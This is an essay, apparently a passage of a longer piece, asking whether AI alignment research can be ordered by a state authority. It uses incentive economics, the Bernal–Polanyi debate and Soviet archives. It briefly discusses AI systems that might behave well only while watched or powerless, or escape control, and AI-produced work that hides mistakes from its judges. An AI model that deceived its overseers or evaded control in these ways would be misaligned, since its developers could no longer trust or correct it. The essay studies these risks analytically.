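# Whether AI safety research can be produced by command

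## What ordering safety research means, and who expects it to work

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, and on checking whether they do. Companies, universities, government institutes and small nonprofits all do some of it, and they can read and criticise one another's results. Suppose instead that a single authority, either a ruler or a state project, controls all AI development in a country. Its leaders come to fear losing control of their AI systems and order their scientists to make the systems safe. The scientists get money, computers and a deadline, but they may not be allowed to report that a method doesn't work. Research under those conditions might make real progress, or it might only produce figures that please the leaders.

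Proposals for a single state project already exist, at least in the United States. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in all kinds of cognitive work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists seven safety features for a project under direct US government control.

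Command research is research whose goals, staff, money and criteria of success come from a superior authority that the researchers cannot openly contradict. Economists call the party that orders and pays for the work the principal, and the party that does it the agent. Most of the trouble arises because the agent knows more about the work. A minister who receives a report that a model is safe usually cannot tell whether the report is sound or flattering, so somebody else has to check it. An independent reviewer is someone who checks a result and whose pay, career and safety do not depend on those who produced or ordered it. This excludes the researchers' colleagues and any inspector whom the minister can dismiss.

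### Funding, goals and criticism

People who argue about "centralised" research often don't distinguish between who pays for it, who picks its goals, and whether anyone is allowed to say that it has failed.

Central funding by itself is ordinary. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives the example of the UK's Alignment Project, which is funded by governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropists. Such a grant need not stop a researcher from publishing that the funder's favourite method fails.

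Setting goals centrally goes further. As the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out, the US government planned, scheduled and coordinated the Manhattan and Apollo projects, even where private firms were integral to the work. An engineer on such a project cannot choose a different goal but can still object to a technical flaw, such as a valve that will leak.

Suppression of criticism means punishing researchers who say that the results are wrong or the goal is unreachable. A private company can do this to its own staff without public money or a state plan, and a state can fund research and set its goals without punishing critics. Secrecy is an intermediate case, because a classified programme reduces the number of possible critics but does not necessarily punish those inside it. Command research in the full sense combines central funding, central goals and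 suppression. Many of the historical cases that people cite for or against it lack at least one of these, and a project that tolerated objections is weak evidence about one that punished them.

### Why alignment is a hard thing to order

A general who orders a bomb can see whether it explodes, but a claim that a future, more capable AI system will behave well may have no decisive test before people rely on it. Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, explains why with an analogy. Suppose people thinking of making Bob dictator of their country first make him mock-dictator of a town, and he behaves well. The townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, and Bob knows it, so his good conduct reveals little about what he would do with an army. Laboratory tests of AI have the same weakness, because the system does not yet have the option of seizing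 power. Soares argues that only a theory of how the system thinks could connect its behavior in tests to its behavior once it has that option, and that the theory would have to be right the first time it counted.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains the difficulty in more detail. Researchers cannot safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does. They therefore measure stand-ins, such as the system's honesty on test questions, the behaviour of weaker models deliberately given a fault, and signals from inside the network. A person then has to judge how much these stand-ins reveal about whether the advanced system would do harm. Bowkis and colleagues class this as a task without clear criteria, on which human judgement goes systematically wrong.

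Researchers then have to combine the results of separate studies. If ten studies share an assumption, they are not ten independent pieces of evidence, and a team that counts them that way can reach a badly overconfident estimate even when no single study is mistaken. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but in alignment they may surface only when a dangerous system is already in use.

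Bowkis and colleagues write about research done by AI systems, but one of their arguments also applies rather well to scientists working under orders. Training on human feedback pushes an AI system towards work that its judges approve of, so the mistakes that survive are the ones those judges are worst at spotting. A scientist whose career depends on a superior's approval works under a similar filter, though the scientist may know that the result is bad. Bowkis and colleagues also distinguish between finding no solution and knowing it, and finding none while believing that one has succeeded. A ruler who hears "we have no solution" can still decide not to build the system, but a ruler who gets a convincing but wrong safety report doesn't know there is a reason to stop.

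The order is also vaguer than "build a bomb." Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that alignment presumes a stable, identifiable set of human intentions or values. *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), in the journal *Mind & Language*, lists other assumptions that may be false, including that alignment is all-or-nothing, that it is mainly a technical problem, and that researchers can state clearly what would count as achieving it. A single ruler avoids part of this problem because it is clear whose values count, even if his wishes shift and conflict. He still has to find out whether the system will follow those wishes in untested situations.

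Research goals differ a good deal in how soon a failure becomes visible and who can see it. The table below gives one example of each kind of goal. A benchmark, in the second row, is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring AI systems. The aether, in the third row, was the medium through which most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled.

| Goal | When failure shows | Who can see it |
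|---|---|---|
| Build a working bomb | At the test or at first use | Everyone present, including the person who gave the order |
| Raise an AI model's benchmark score | Soon after each round of training | The team, and whomever the team tells |
| Explain how light travels by means of the aether | After decades, through other people's experiments | Anyone who follows the published research |
| Establish that a more capable future system will behave well | Possibly not until people rely on it | Possibly everyone, too late to correct the error |

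A bomb is hard to fake. A benchmark score is easier, but a suspicious superior can have someone else rerun the test. Belief in the aether took longer to correct. As Bowkis and colleagues recount, physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. That correction depended on people who were free to publish against the accepted view. For the future AI system, even this kind of correction may come too late, so a ruler has to rely on people arguing honestly over the indirect evidence beforehand.

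Not all alignment research is of this last sort, however. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, which is common in research on making AI more capable, they ask whether a metric improved. In normal science they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. In conceptual research they can do little except think about the question, and humanity's record there is much weaker. Carlsmith counts many alignment experiments as normal science, so he is more hopeful about them. If he is right, an authority could order a good deal of useful alignment work and have it checked in the usual ways. The main difficulty would be judging from those experiments whether the next system is safe.

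People disagree about how large that step is. A commenter on Soares's essay cites the Wright brothers, who found that much of the accepted aerodynamics was wrong, collected their own data, and worked out how to steer an aircraft once they had a glider good enough to steer. On this view, building and testing will teach people most of what they need. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit that wants safety guarantees designed in from the start, argues that tests can find failures but cannot show that whole classes of failure are absent. The Wrights could also crash a glider and build another. The disagreement comes down to whether AI developers will still be able to fail and try again when failure matters most.

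### The case for a directed effort, and the doubts

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposes ordering alignment research more or less outright. The US government would compel the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a common venture, under officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, and to disclose their plans in confidence. It would build high-security data centres with no connection to outside networks and require the companies to collaborate on alignment research. It would also give academic and other outside scientists testbeds for studying the insides of large models, and run a computing platform for the government's own AI.

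The rules would follow three colours, on the pattern of biosafety levels:

- Green covers work that uses or extends existing models, and companies could carry on as before.
- Orange covers models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Companies would have to disclose their plans, accept safety tests and external audits, and keep the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private.
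- Red covers the largest and riskiest training runs, which the government would allow only inside its own secured data centres.

This rests on the claim that companies will not pay for some safety work. A private firm has little reason to train a model to be bad on purpose in order to study how it goes wrong, or to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an inefficient model because its workings are easier to read. The government can afford both. The Foundation for American Innovation compares an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4 with the original Manhattan Project's cost of $24 billion in today's money. It wants the government to build models, including dangerous ones, before the market does, so that it can learn early what is coming. If alignment then turns out to be as hard as the pessimists believe, the project would at least supply "a non-speculative basis for shutting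 it all down".

The plan compels companies without silencing anyone. It would even give independent groups such as Redwood Research a large say in the research priorities, or let them run the project. Its weakness is that the most dangerous systems, those in the red tier, would get the least outside scrutiny. The rules for orange work include external audits, while those for red work, for security reasons, provide for official oversight and top-secret sites instead.

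The officials would also have to recognise bad news, and Soares expects they could not. One team would tell them that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its tests show no ability to deceive yet, and a third that it will have AI systems solve alignment. He thinks officials might cope if several teams had competing theories of how AI minds work and had shown what those theories could do, but a decree cannot produce such work.

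Van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a project with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. To succeed, its managers and researchers would need a common understanding of the problem and a rough roadmap to a solution. In his view neither existed, and very large sums would not make up for the lack. He doubted that even 40 highly motivated top scientists could finish in a few years, because conceptual progress does not divide neatly among many people. A commenter adds that the atomic bomb's designers started from much firmer theory. In simplified form, they had two unknown quantities, how much uranium a bomb needed and how fast they could separate it.

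Van Merwijk's worry that few leading scientists would take the problem seriously has dated, since a British government institute now employs researchers to work on it. His concern about the roadmap still applies, because Bowkis and colleagues at that institute, writing four years after him, call the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. Scale can be useful even so. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes hundreds to thousands of full-time researchers, but it would attract them with computing power, good wages and autonomy, and command research withholds autonomy.

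Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a nonprofit, describes incentives for safety that a country would lose by merging its AI projects into one. Forethought accepts that rivals race and that racing can crowd out safety, but rivals also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish technical safety work so as to look more responsible than the competition, and to build safer products where customers can tell the difference. A merger would also leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise to recognise malpractice and a motive to expose it. A single project could adopt its own checks and balances, but Forethought expects these to be easier to abandon, since the project's survival would not depend on them.

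This is an argument from incentives, and Forethought doesn't count how often AI companies have caught one another's mistakes. The argument is also weaker for faults that companies share, because a company gains much less by exposing a competitor's fault if its own system has the same one. But Forethought had in mind a Western country, where courts and newspapers would outlast the merger. The loss of rival companies would matter more under a ruler who also controls the courts and newspapers.

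On the other hand, a single project is freer to slow down because it has no domestic competitor to beat. If pooling the country's computing power also lengthens its lead over foreign rivals, the project has more time to stop and test when its systems first become dangerous. And if one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, every additional project is another chance to build it. A frightened ruler could also order a halt, whereas no company today can halt its whole industry. Forethought takes this argument seriously but doubts that the advantage is large, because teams inside one project may race each other, China may centralise and speed up in response, and pausing may be politically hard for a project founded to beat China.

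Forethought thinks it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but its best guess is "probably net bad" because of the danger of concentrated power. It thinks centralising could either raise or lower the risk of losing control to AI, and it puts the probability of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, which it acknowledges is lower than many others would say. Someone who puts that probability much higher could accept most of the analysis and still prefer a single project for the extra time it might provide.

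That time could come without a monopoly, though. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario offered as a recommendation, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The plan requires a degree of cooperation between the US, China and everyone else that may never happen. But it would give the scientists their extra years and let outsiders read their work.

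## What theory predicts about research done to order

### Bernal's plan and Polanyi's jigsaw

Scientists were already arguing about planned research in the 1930s. J. D. Bernal, a communist and crystallographer at Cambridge, made the best-known case for it. In *The Social Function of Science* (1938), he blamed hunger, slavery and war on outdated political and economic systems, because he thought the technical means of ending them already existed. He expected a well-funded scientific effort to remove other evils that still looked permanent, and he called the starving of useful research "but one step removed from the starving of man".

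Bernal developed the essay into a book, published in 1939 under the same title. Pielke (2014) explains in *In Retrospect* that Bernal made usefulness the central aim of science and the purpose of state support for it. Bernal was the first to estimate what whole governments spent on research. He thought the Soviet Union was the only state where science was doing its proper job.

Bernal's argument is most persuasive when a piece of work would benefit everyone but no one has a reason to do it. The Foundation for American Innovation makes the same argument when it says that companies won't pay to train a bad model just to study it. A planner who can see the whole field can notice that such work is missing and pay someone to do it. The planners also drew a second argument from the Second World War. At a meeting in London in January 1943, Bernal said that scientists had learned during the war,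 for the first time, how to work rapidly and effectively.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist at Manchester, became the planners' main opponent. Beddelem traces his involvement to a 1935 visit to the Soviet Union, where the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin told him that comprehensive planning of science was compatible with limited academic freedom. Polanyi came to think that planning would stop science altogether.

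Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces into a separate room, almost nothing fits. If each works alone with a full set of pieces, the group does little better than its best member. The helpers work fast only when they sit around one table, where each can see every piece the others place and look for the next step it makes possible. A supervisor who told each helper which piece to try would reduce the group to what one person can think of. Polanyi argues that scientists work like the helpers at the table, reading one another's published results and choosing their next problems accordingly.

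Polanyi also explains how scientists judge work that no one person understands. Each scientist is competent in a small area and can assess the neighbouring ones. Because these areas overlap, chains of neighbours connect astronomy to medicine and keep standards roughly equal between them. He describes the resulting authority as "established between scientists, not above them". A minister is not part of such a chain, and secrecy breaks it wherever a scientist may not read a neighbour's work.

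Polanyi did not object to state money, even from a single source, as long as scientists' own opinion decided who received it. He also didn't think that opinion was infallible. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments that, if correct, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiments, but they didn't believe the results and ignored them. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by doing so. Still, a free community could ignore a correct warning about an AI system in the same way.

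Polanyi's evidence against planning is weaker than his argument. In 1945 a government committee asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. A year later the Society sent out seven recommendations for new schools of research, including one for analytic chemistry. Nobody at Manchester mentioned it to Polanyi, a chemistry professor there. He concluded that a central authority cannot improve on what scientists do spontaneously. But the Society could only make recommendations, so the episode is weak evidence about what an authority that controls salaries and laboratories could do.

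Polanyi also gives the example of a BBC radio broadcast in January 1945, when he and Bertrand Russell were asked about technical uses of the theory of relativity and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. He argues that Einstein could not have aimed at the bomb and that no planner in 1905 could have ordered the discoveries behind it. That is true, but by the time of the broadcast a state project had been building the bomb to order for years. Once the main discoveries exist, an authority can direct people to use them. Polanyi partly concedes this, since he accepts that scientists willingly turn to public tasks in emergencies and leaves industrial and government laboratories out of his argument. *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (Hartl, 2012) likewise recommends keeping his warnings but moderating his conclusions.

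Whether an order could speed up alignment research therefore depends a good deal on whether the main discoveries have been made. It could if the field resembles physics in 1942, but if the field is closer to physics in 1900, Polanyi's argument applies almost in full. His jigsaw analogy also makes alignment look easier than it is, because everyone working on a jigsaw can see whether a piece fits, whereas an alignment method can seem to work for years when it doesn't.

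Bernal would probably have agreed with Polanyi that scientists need to see one another's results. *Red information scientist*, a study of his archive, describes his blueprint for reforming scientific communication in Britain. In a 1938 essay, he wrote of scientists at work, "Not orders, but advice, determine action", and insisted that the advice must be honest and disinterested. So he and Polanyi disagreed over who should choose the goals of science, but neither defended punishing people for bad news. A ruler who quotes Bernal in support of command research leaves out the honest advice on which his plan depends. Bernal seems to have expected scientists to give such advice because they share a purpose. Economists who study incentives ask what happens when giving it harms the adviser.

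### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about schools. Some people wanted to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics replied that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered, and that a flat salary would be better. Earlier incentive models could not represent this objection because they gave the worker only one task.

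In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides effort among several tasks. The principal cannot see the effort, only a measured result that contains some noise. The principal pays the agent a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to the measured result. The agent divides effort to maximize the wage minus the burden of the work and the discomfort of an uncertain income.

In a simple example, a researcher has 10 hours to divide between two tasks. One is improving a safety score, which the principal can measure, and an hour of it is worth 1 to the principal. The other is looking for ways the safety method fails. Nobody can measure that work, but an hour of it is worth 3. On a fixed salary, the researcher has no financial reason to prefer either task and follows an instruction to split the time evenly, so the principal gets 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 20. If the principal adds a bonus for the score, every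 hour of searching costs the researcher an hour's bonus, so the researcher spends all 10 hours on the score and the principal gets 10. The work is now worth half as much, but the principal sees only the measured result, which has doubled.

The example is deliberately stark. It assumes that the researcher cares only about pay, finds the two tasks equally tiring and works the same 10 hours whatever the pay. It also assumes that the tenth hour on a task is worth as much as the first, so the ideal would actually be to search for all 10 hours and get 30. In practice a laboratory needs some of both. Relaxing the assumptions weakens the result in several ways:

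- If the researcher would give up more than the hourly bonus in order to keep searching, the bonus changes nothing.
- If the bonus makes the researcher work longer, some of the loss comes back. To recover all of it, the researcher would have to work 20 hours instead of 10.
- If finding failures is the quickest way to raise the score, a bonus on the score also pays for searching.
- If someone can count the failures found, even roughly, the principal can pay for those too.

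Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the case in which one task is measured and the other is not. The best bonus rate on the measured task is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r · σ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the principal of a little more measured and unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task adds to the burden of doing more of the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task becomes more burdensome by itself. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement. Noise and dislike of risk make the denominator larger and the bonus smaller, as in the older models. The subtraction in the numerator is new. With B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 3, as in the example, the best bonus falls to zero when C₁₂ reaches a third of C₂₂. Beyond that, the principal would do best to charge researchers for raising the score. When the two tasks help each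 other, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus rises.

The strongest result in Holmström and Milgrom's "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991) concerns work that has no value unless some of an unmeasured task gets done. The paper assumes that people will work up to a certain point without extra pay, because some work is pleasant. The best contract is then a flat wage with no bonus, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for the measured task would draw all the effort away from the unmeasured one and leave the principal with nothing of value. Alignment research comes close to this case, since a safety method that nobody has seriously tried to break gives very little assurance.

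In the model, researchers will look for failures if a ruler pays them flat salaries and tells them to, so none of this counts against state research as such. The danger comes from a plan target, a figure that a superior sets in advance and uses to reward or punish subordinates. Dismissal for a low score works much like a bonus for a high one, since both give researchers a reason to spend their time raising the score instead of looking for failures. In the model, a principal who ties pay to a noisy measure must compensate the agent for the risk, or the agent will not take the job. Scientists who cannot leave can't demand that compensation, so a ruler has one less reason to use targets sparingly.

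Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the jobs, so that one person gets the measurable tasks and strong incentives, and another gets the unmeasurable tasks and a flat wage. In the example, one researcher with a bonus produces 10 and a colleague who only searches for failures produces 30. Their total of 40 equals that of two people who each divide their time evenly, and is twice that of two people on bonuses. This is an economic argument for a separate team that searches for failures. It assumes that the first researcher cannot stop the second from reporting. If both answer to a director who is judged on the score, the director has a reason to reassign the searcher.

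So far the score has accurately measured the work it covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her class answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. If a laboratory can raise its score in a similar way, for instance by training a model on the test questions, even the hours spent on measured work may produce nothing of value.

### Targets that rise with results

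A planner who doesn't know what a laboratory can do will tend to base its target on what it did last year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this an almost universal feature of economic planning. It gives managers a reason to hold back, because they have to weigh the reward for doing very well this year against a harder target next year. Economists call this restraint the ratchet effect, because targets rise more easily than they fall. Bhaskar (2014) recounts that the idea was prominent in discussions of Soviet planning. The problem also occurs in capitalist firms.

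*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) attributes the ratchet effect to two conditions. The firm knows its own capacity better than the planner does, and the planner cannot commit to a rule for revising targets. If the planner could credibly promise to leave next year's target alone, the firm would have no reason to hide what it can do. But the firm expects the planner to raise the next target after a good result, so it has a reason to hide its capacity.

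In alignment research the harm depends on what the target counts. If the target is a safety score, a laboratory with a much better method might release the improvement a little at a time. The delay would waste time and make the ruler underestimate his scientists, but it would not lead him to trust a dangerous system. A quota for faults found is worse. If a team must find 30 faults a year and finds 50, reporting them all may raise next year's quota to 50. The team could instead report 32 and save 18 to count toward the next quota, but the system would meanwhile run with 18 known faults that had not been reported. Counting the failures found can correct the multitask problem, but it gives researchers a reason to withhold failures if the count also sets the next quota.

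*Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, by Roland and Sekkat, links the ratchet to the state being the only employer of managers. When the private sector is large enough, managers can leave, which makes the government's promises to them more credible. Forethought's case against merging AI projects is mostly about how rival companies scrutinise one another. By Roland and Sekkat's reasoning, merging may also make a director's promises less credible, because a scientist in a country with one AI project has no other laboratory to move to when the director breaks his word.

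A long relationship does not necessarily solve the problem either. Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* models a firm that can offer only short-term contracts to a worker who knows his own productivity. When both sides are extremely patient and the firm initially thinks a productive worker unlikely, it offers the same contract to both kinds of worker and never learns which it has. When it thinks a productive worker likely, it fires the unproductive one at the start. By analogy, a ruler who cannot commit to future terms might employ his scientists for decades without learning what they can do.

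Some evidence suggests that the ratchet is weaker in practice than these models imply. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that superiors raised targets after good results, yet managers who had done well reported that their next target was easier to reach. The increases apparently left them some slack, and the study rejects the hypothesis that ratcheting destroys incentives. The finding was stronger where successful managers had more private information about their future performance, which is where theory predicts the most hiding. But the study covers high-level managers and executives, who can usually find another employer. It shows that a sensible superior can raise targets without destroying incentives, but a frightened ruler with a deadline may not do so.

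### Who can approve a project

Research also goes wrong when honest people misjudge what to fund. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compare two ways of organising fallible judges. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project before it goes ahead. In a polyarchy, their word for a decentralised system, a project that one judge rejects can go to another, and one approval is enough.

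Suppose two judges each approve 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy: both must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy: either can approve | 96% | 51% |

A hierarchy loses more than a third of the good projects but stops almost all the bad ones, while a polyarchy keeps nearly all the good projects and lets through half of the bad ones. Which is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. Funding a bad research idea usually wastes a few salaries, whereas rejecting the one idea that would have worked may delay progress by years. That favours many independent funders while researchers are still looking for methods. When the decision is whether to switch on a system that might escape control, one wrong approval can do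 more harm than any number of wrong refusals, so a series of vetoes looks much better.

A single authority could in principle give its laboratories freedom to explore and then require several approvals before deployment. By contrast, when AI companies compete, any one of them can release a system that the others would have rejected. Forethought raises the same worry, and on this point theory supports centralisation. In *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design*, Stiglitz also offers an explanation of why most economies stop relying on markets in crises such as wars, so this branch of economics does not always favour markets over planning.

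But the 9 per cent in the table requires both officials to judge each project on its merits. If the second official signs whatever the first has signed, the hierarchy approves 30 per cent of bad projects, as a single judge would. If both know that the ruler wants a particular project, they may approve it whether it is good or bad. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) makes the more general point that an organisation with enough decision makers in the right arrangement can reach perfect decisions, even if each of them does only slightly better than chance. Cost normally prevents this. Fear can prevent it too if the ruler punishes officials for rejecting projects, because an official who approves everything does no better than chance, and adding more such officials does not improve the decision.

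*Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) looks at who appoints managers and finds that their quality varies more over time in a centralised system. A very capable person at the top greatly improves appointments, and an incapable one presumably makes them much worse. A commanded alignment programme could therefore be excellent under one director and hopeless under the next. That variation is a disadvantage for a field that may have to be right the first time, even if the average is as good as anywhere else.

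### What a reported success is worth under fear

Punishing bad news changes how much confidence good news justifies. Suppose an alignment method has a 50 per cent chance of working before it is tested. A method that works passes the test 90 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't still passes 20 per cent of the time. If the laboratory reports honestly, a pass should raise the ruler's confidence from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent.

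Of 800 methods, 400 work and 400 don't. The test passes 360 of the methods that work and 80 of those that don't, for a total of 440. A pass therefore raises the probability that a method works from 0.5 to 360/440, or about 0.82.

Now suppose that the laboratory fears punishment and reports three quarters of its failures as passes. The test failed 40 methods that work and 320 that don't, so the laboratory falsely reports passes for 30 that work and 240 that don't. The ruler now receives 710 reports of success, but only 390 of those methods work. A method reported as a pass therefore has about a 0.55 chance of working, hardly better than the 0.5 chance before the test. If a reviewer then exposes half of the concealed failures, the chance rises to about 0.65.

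| | Passes reported | Methods among them that work | Probability that a reported pass works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest laboratory | 440 | 360 | 0.82 |
| Three quarters of failures concealed | 710 | 390 | 0.55 |
| The same, with half of the concealed failures exposed | 575 | 375 | 0.65 |

The ruler is worst off when he is in the second row but believes he is in the first. He expects about 18 of every 100 approved methods to be useless, but 45 are. The rise in reported successes from 440 to 710 may even encourage him. If he suspects concealment, he can treat every pass as having only a 0.55 chance of being real, but then an honest laboratory has no way to convince him that its success is real.

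A reviewer who catches half of the concealed failures restores less than half of the confidence in a reported pass that concealment removed. Raising that confidence to 0.75 would require the reviewer to catch about 83 per cent of them. If the first reviewer catches half, a second who independently catches half of the rest would raise it to about 0.72. Each further reviewer adds less, because confidence would reach only 0.82 even if every failure were reported honestly.

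The test sets that ceiling, and a weaker test lowers it considerably. If a method that doesn't work passes 60 per cent of the time instead of 20, the probability that a method works is only 0.60 after an honest pass and about 0.52 after a pass from the frightened laboratory. Concealment then does less harm because there was less information to conceal. An inspector who checks only whether the laboratory recorded its results correctly can't help much in that case. The ruler needs someone who is free to say that the test is too easy and to design a harder one.

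The calculation also treats the amount of concealment as fixed, although a good reviewer should deter some of it. Suppose the laboratory's director faces a penalty of 10 if he reports a failure and 15 if he conceals it and the reviewer exposes him. With a one-in-two chance of exposure, the penalty for concealment averages 7.5, so he conceals. Raising the penalty for exposed concealment to 25 would bring the average to 12.5, and he would report the failure. Lowering the penalty for honest failure to 5 would work just as well, even with the penalty for exposed concealment still at 15. A ruler who already dismisses people for honest failure therefore needs a punishment considerably worse than dismissal to deter concealment, but an ordinary sanction is enough if he tolerates honest failure.

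All of this fails if the ruler also punishes the reviewer for bad news. The chance of exposure then falls towards zero, and reported passes go back to 0.55. The ruler may still believe them more than before, because the reviewer has now signed them too.

### Motives the models leave out

These models show the direction of an incentive's effect, but they don't estimate how much other motives counteract it. Some of those motives could be strong among alignment researchers.

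Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model makes some allowance for professional pride, since people in it may do some work for its own sake. A researcher who enjoys breaking things may keep doing it even if it means losing a bonus. No formula can predict whether the same person, under pressure, would keep doing it if it meant losing a career or endangering their family.

Researchers who fear disaster have a personal reason to tell the truth that a factory manager hiding a steel shortfall does not. But responsibility for a disaster is spread over many people, and a researcher who reports a failure may be punished alone. Imagine a scientist who considers losing control of AI a thousand times as bad as being dismissed. If she thinks concealing one failure raises the chance of that outcome by one in 10,000, the expected harm to her is a tenth of a dismissal, and she would stay silent if she considered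 only herself. If she is the last person to sign before deployment and thinks her silence raises the chance by one in 10, the expected harm is a hundred dismissals, and she should speak. Fear of disaster should therefore produce more honesty at the final decision than in the years of ordinary research on which that decision depends. Someone who also cared about the harm to everyone else would speak up much earlier.

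The ruler's wish for the truth matters most, since he sets the penalties. He shares the danger if his AI escapes control, so he has a better reason than most superiors to want bad news. He could pay flat salaries, protect his critics and let outsiders test the systems. But his scientists would still have to believe that the protection will last after they report news he hates. The results of the ratchet models depend on a planner who cannot bind himself to such a promise, and a ruler above the courts can take back any promise. Perhaps a long record of rewarding people who brought him bad news would persuade them, but he would need to have started it before the danger frightened him.

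## What the archives show about Soviet research

The Soviet state employed nearly all of the country's scientists and paid for nearly all of their work, so it is the obvious place to look for the behaviour that the economists predict. Since it collapsed in 1991, historians have been able to read many of the files in which officials argued about what they were getting for the money. Much of the theory holds up, but people in the system were much less obedient than the phrase "command economy" suggests, and in at least one case the state abandoned a bad idea sooner than some Western companies did.

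### How the state ordered research

Soviet researchers worked in the institutes of the Academy of Sciences, in universities and technical colleges, and in the institutes and design bureaus of the army and the industrial ministries. Design bureaus developed products up to the working prototype, and factories then manufactured them. Under Stalin, the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee) set yearly cash limits for the ministries, and officials further down divided the money. Each institute had an annual plan of the themes it would investigate. *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (Harrison 2004) describes NII-3, a rocket institute that planned to spend 11.7 million rubles on research in 1940. Some of this money came from the state budget, some from contracts, mainly with the Red Army, and the rest from the ministry that owned the institute.

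Soviet research was formally run by command, but officials seldom knew what to command because the engineers knew far more about what might work. So the engineers wrote proposals and lobbied until somebody powerful turned one into a decree. In 1941 the minister for the aircraft industry told a deputy prime minister that Soviet work on jet engines had begun with the proposals of a few engineers. Harrison finds many more decisions to merge or cancel projects than to start them, and the authorities' main problem was restraining inventors.

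They also had trouble judging what they got back. According to Harrison, in *Providing for Defense*, institutes reported to their superiors on a standard form that gave the number of research topics, the percentage of the budget used, and the number of prototypes built, tested or accepted. An institute could do well on all of these figures with research that led nowhere. In May 1942, when the war had made engineers very scarce, the director of NII-3 complained that one of his departments had 26 topics for 10 engineers. Some topics were outside the institute's field, and the staff had taken them on instead of passing them to people with the right experience. He didn't blame the reporting form, but counting topics gave institutes no reason to reduce their number.

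Researchers also hid work from the plan. If a ministry refused a proposal, designers sometimes began anyway with resources meant for something else, then used the first results to ask for official support. Harrison repeats an anecdote about Abram Ioffe, who directed a physics institute in Leningrad in the 1930s. Ioffe was under pressure to do more applied research, so he unofficially gave some young atomic physicists a laboratory and put a sign on the door that read "Stockroom". The party's inspectors walked past it. The story may have been embellished, but if it is true, the physicists judged the importance of their subject better than the inspectors did, and gaming a plan can sometimes protect good research from it.

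Bonuses offered a more ordinary opportunity for abuse. In 1938 auditors found that the central institute for aircraft engines was running 19 separate incentive schemes, which had paid out 1.2 million rubles the year before. In 1940 an audit accused the director of NII-3 of collecting 19,250 rubles on top of his salary in 18 months. That was about two years' pay for one of his engineers. The audit also accused him of using bonuses to pay off colleagues and bosses. Harrison treats these charges with caution, noting in *The Market for Inventions* that there were hardly any rules for such payments, so an investigator could easily make an innocent one look corrupt afterwards.

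### Results that nobody had to use

After the war, the government tried to use contracts to make research more useful. *R&D Contracts in the Soviet Union* (Martens, 1984) traces this attempt through Soviet laws and lawyers' arguments. A large problem was that the officials who managed state-funded research often didn't consult the factories that might use it. In 1961, new rules pushed institutes towards self-financing, or covering their costs from contracts with customers.

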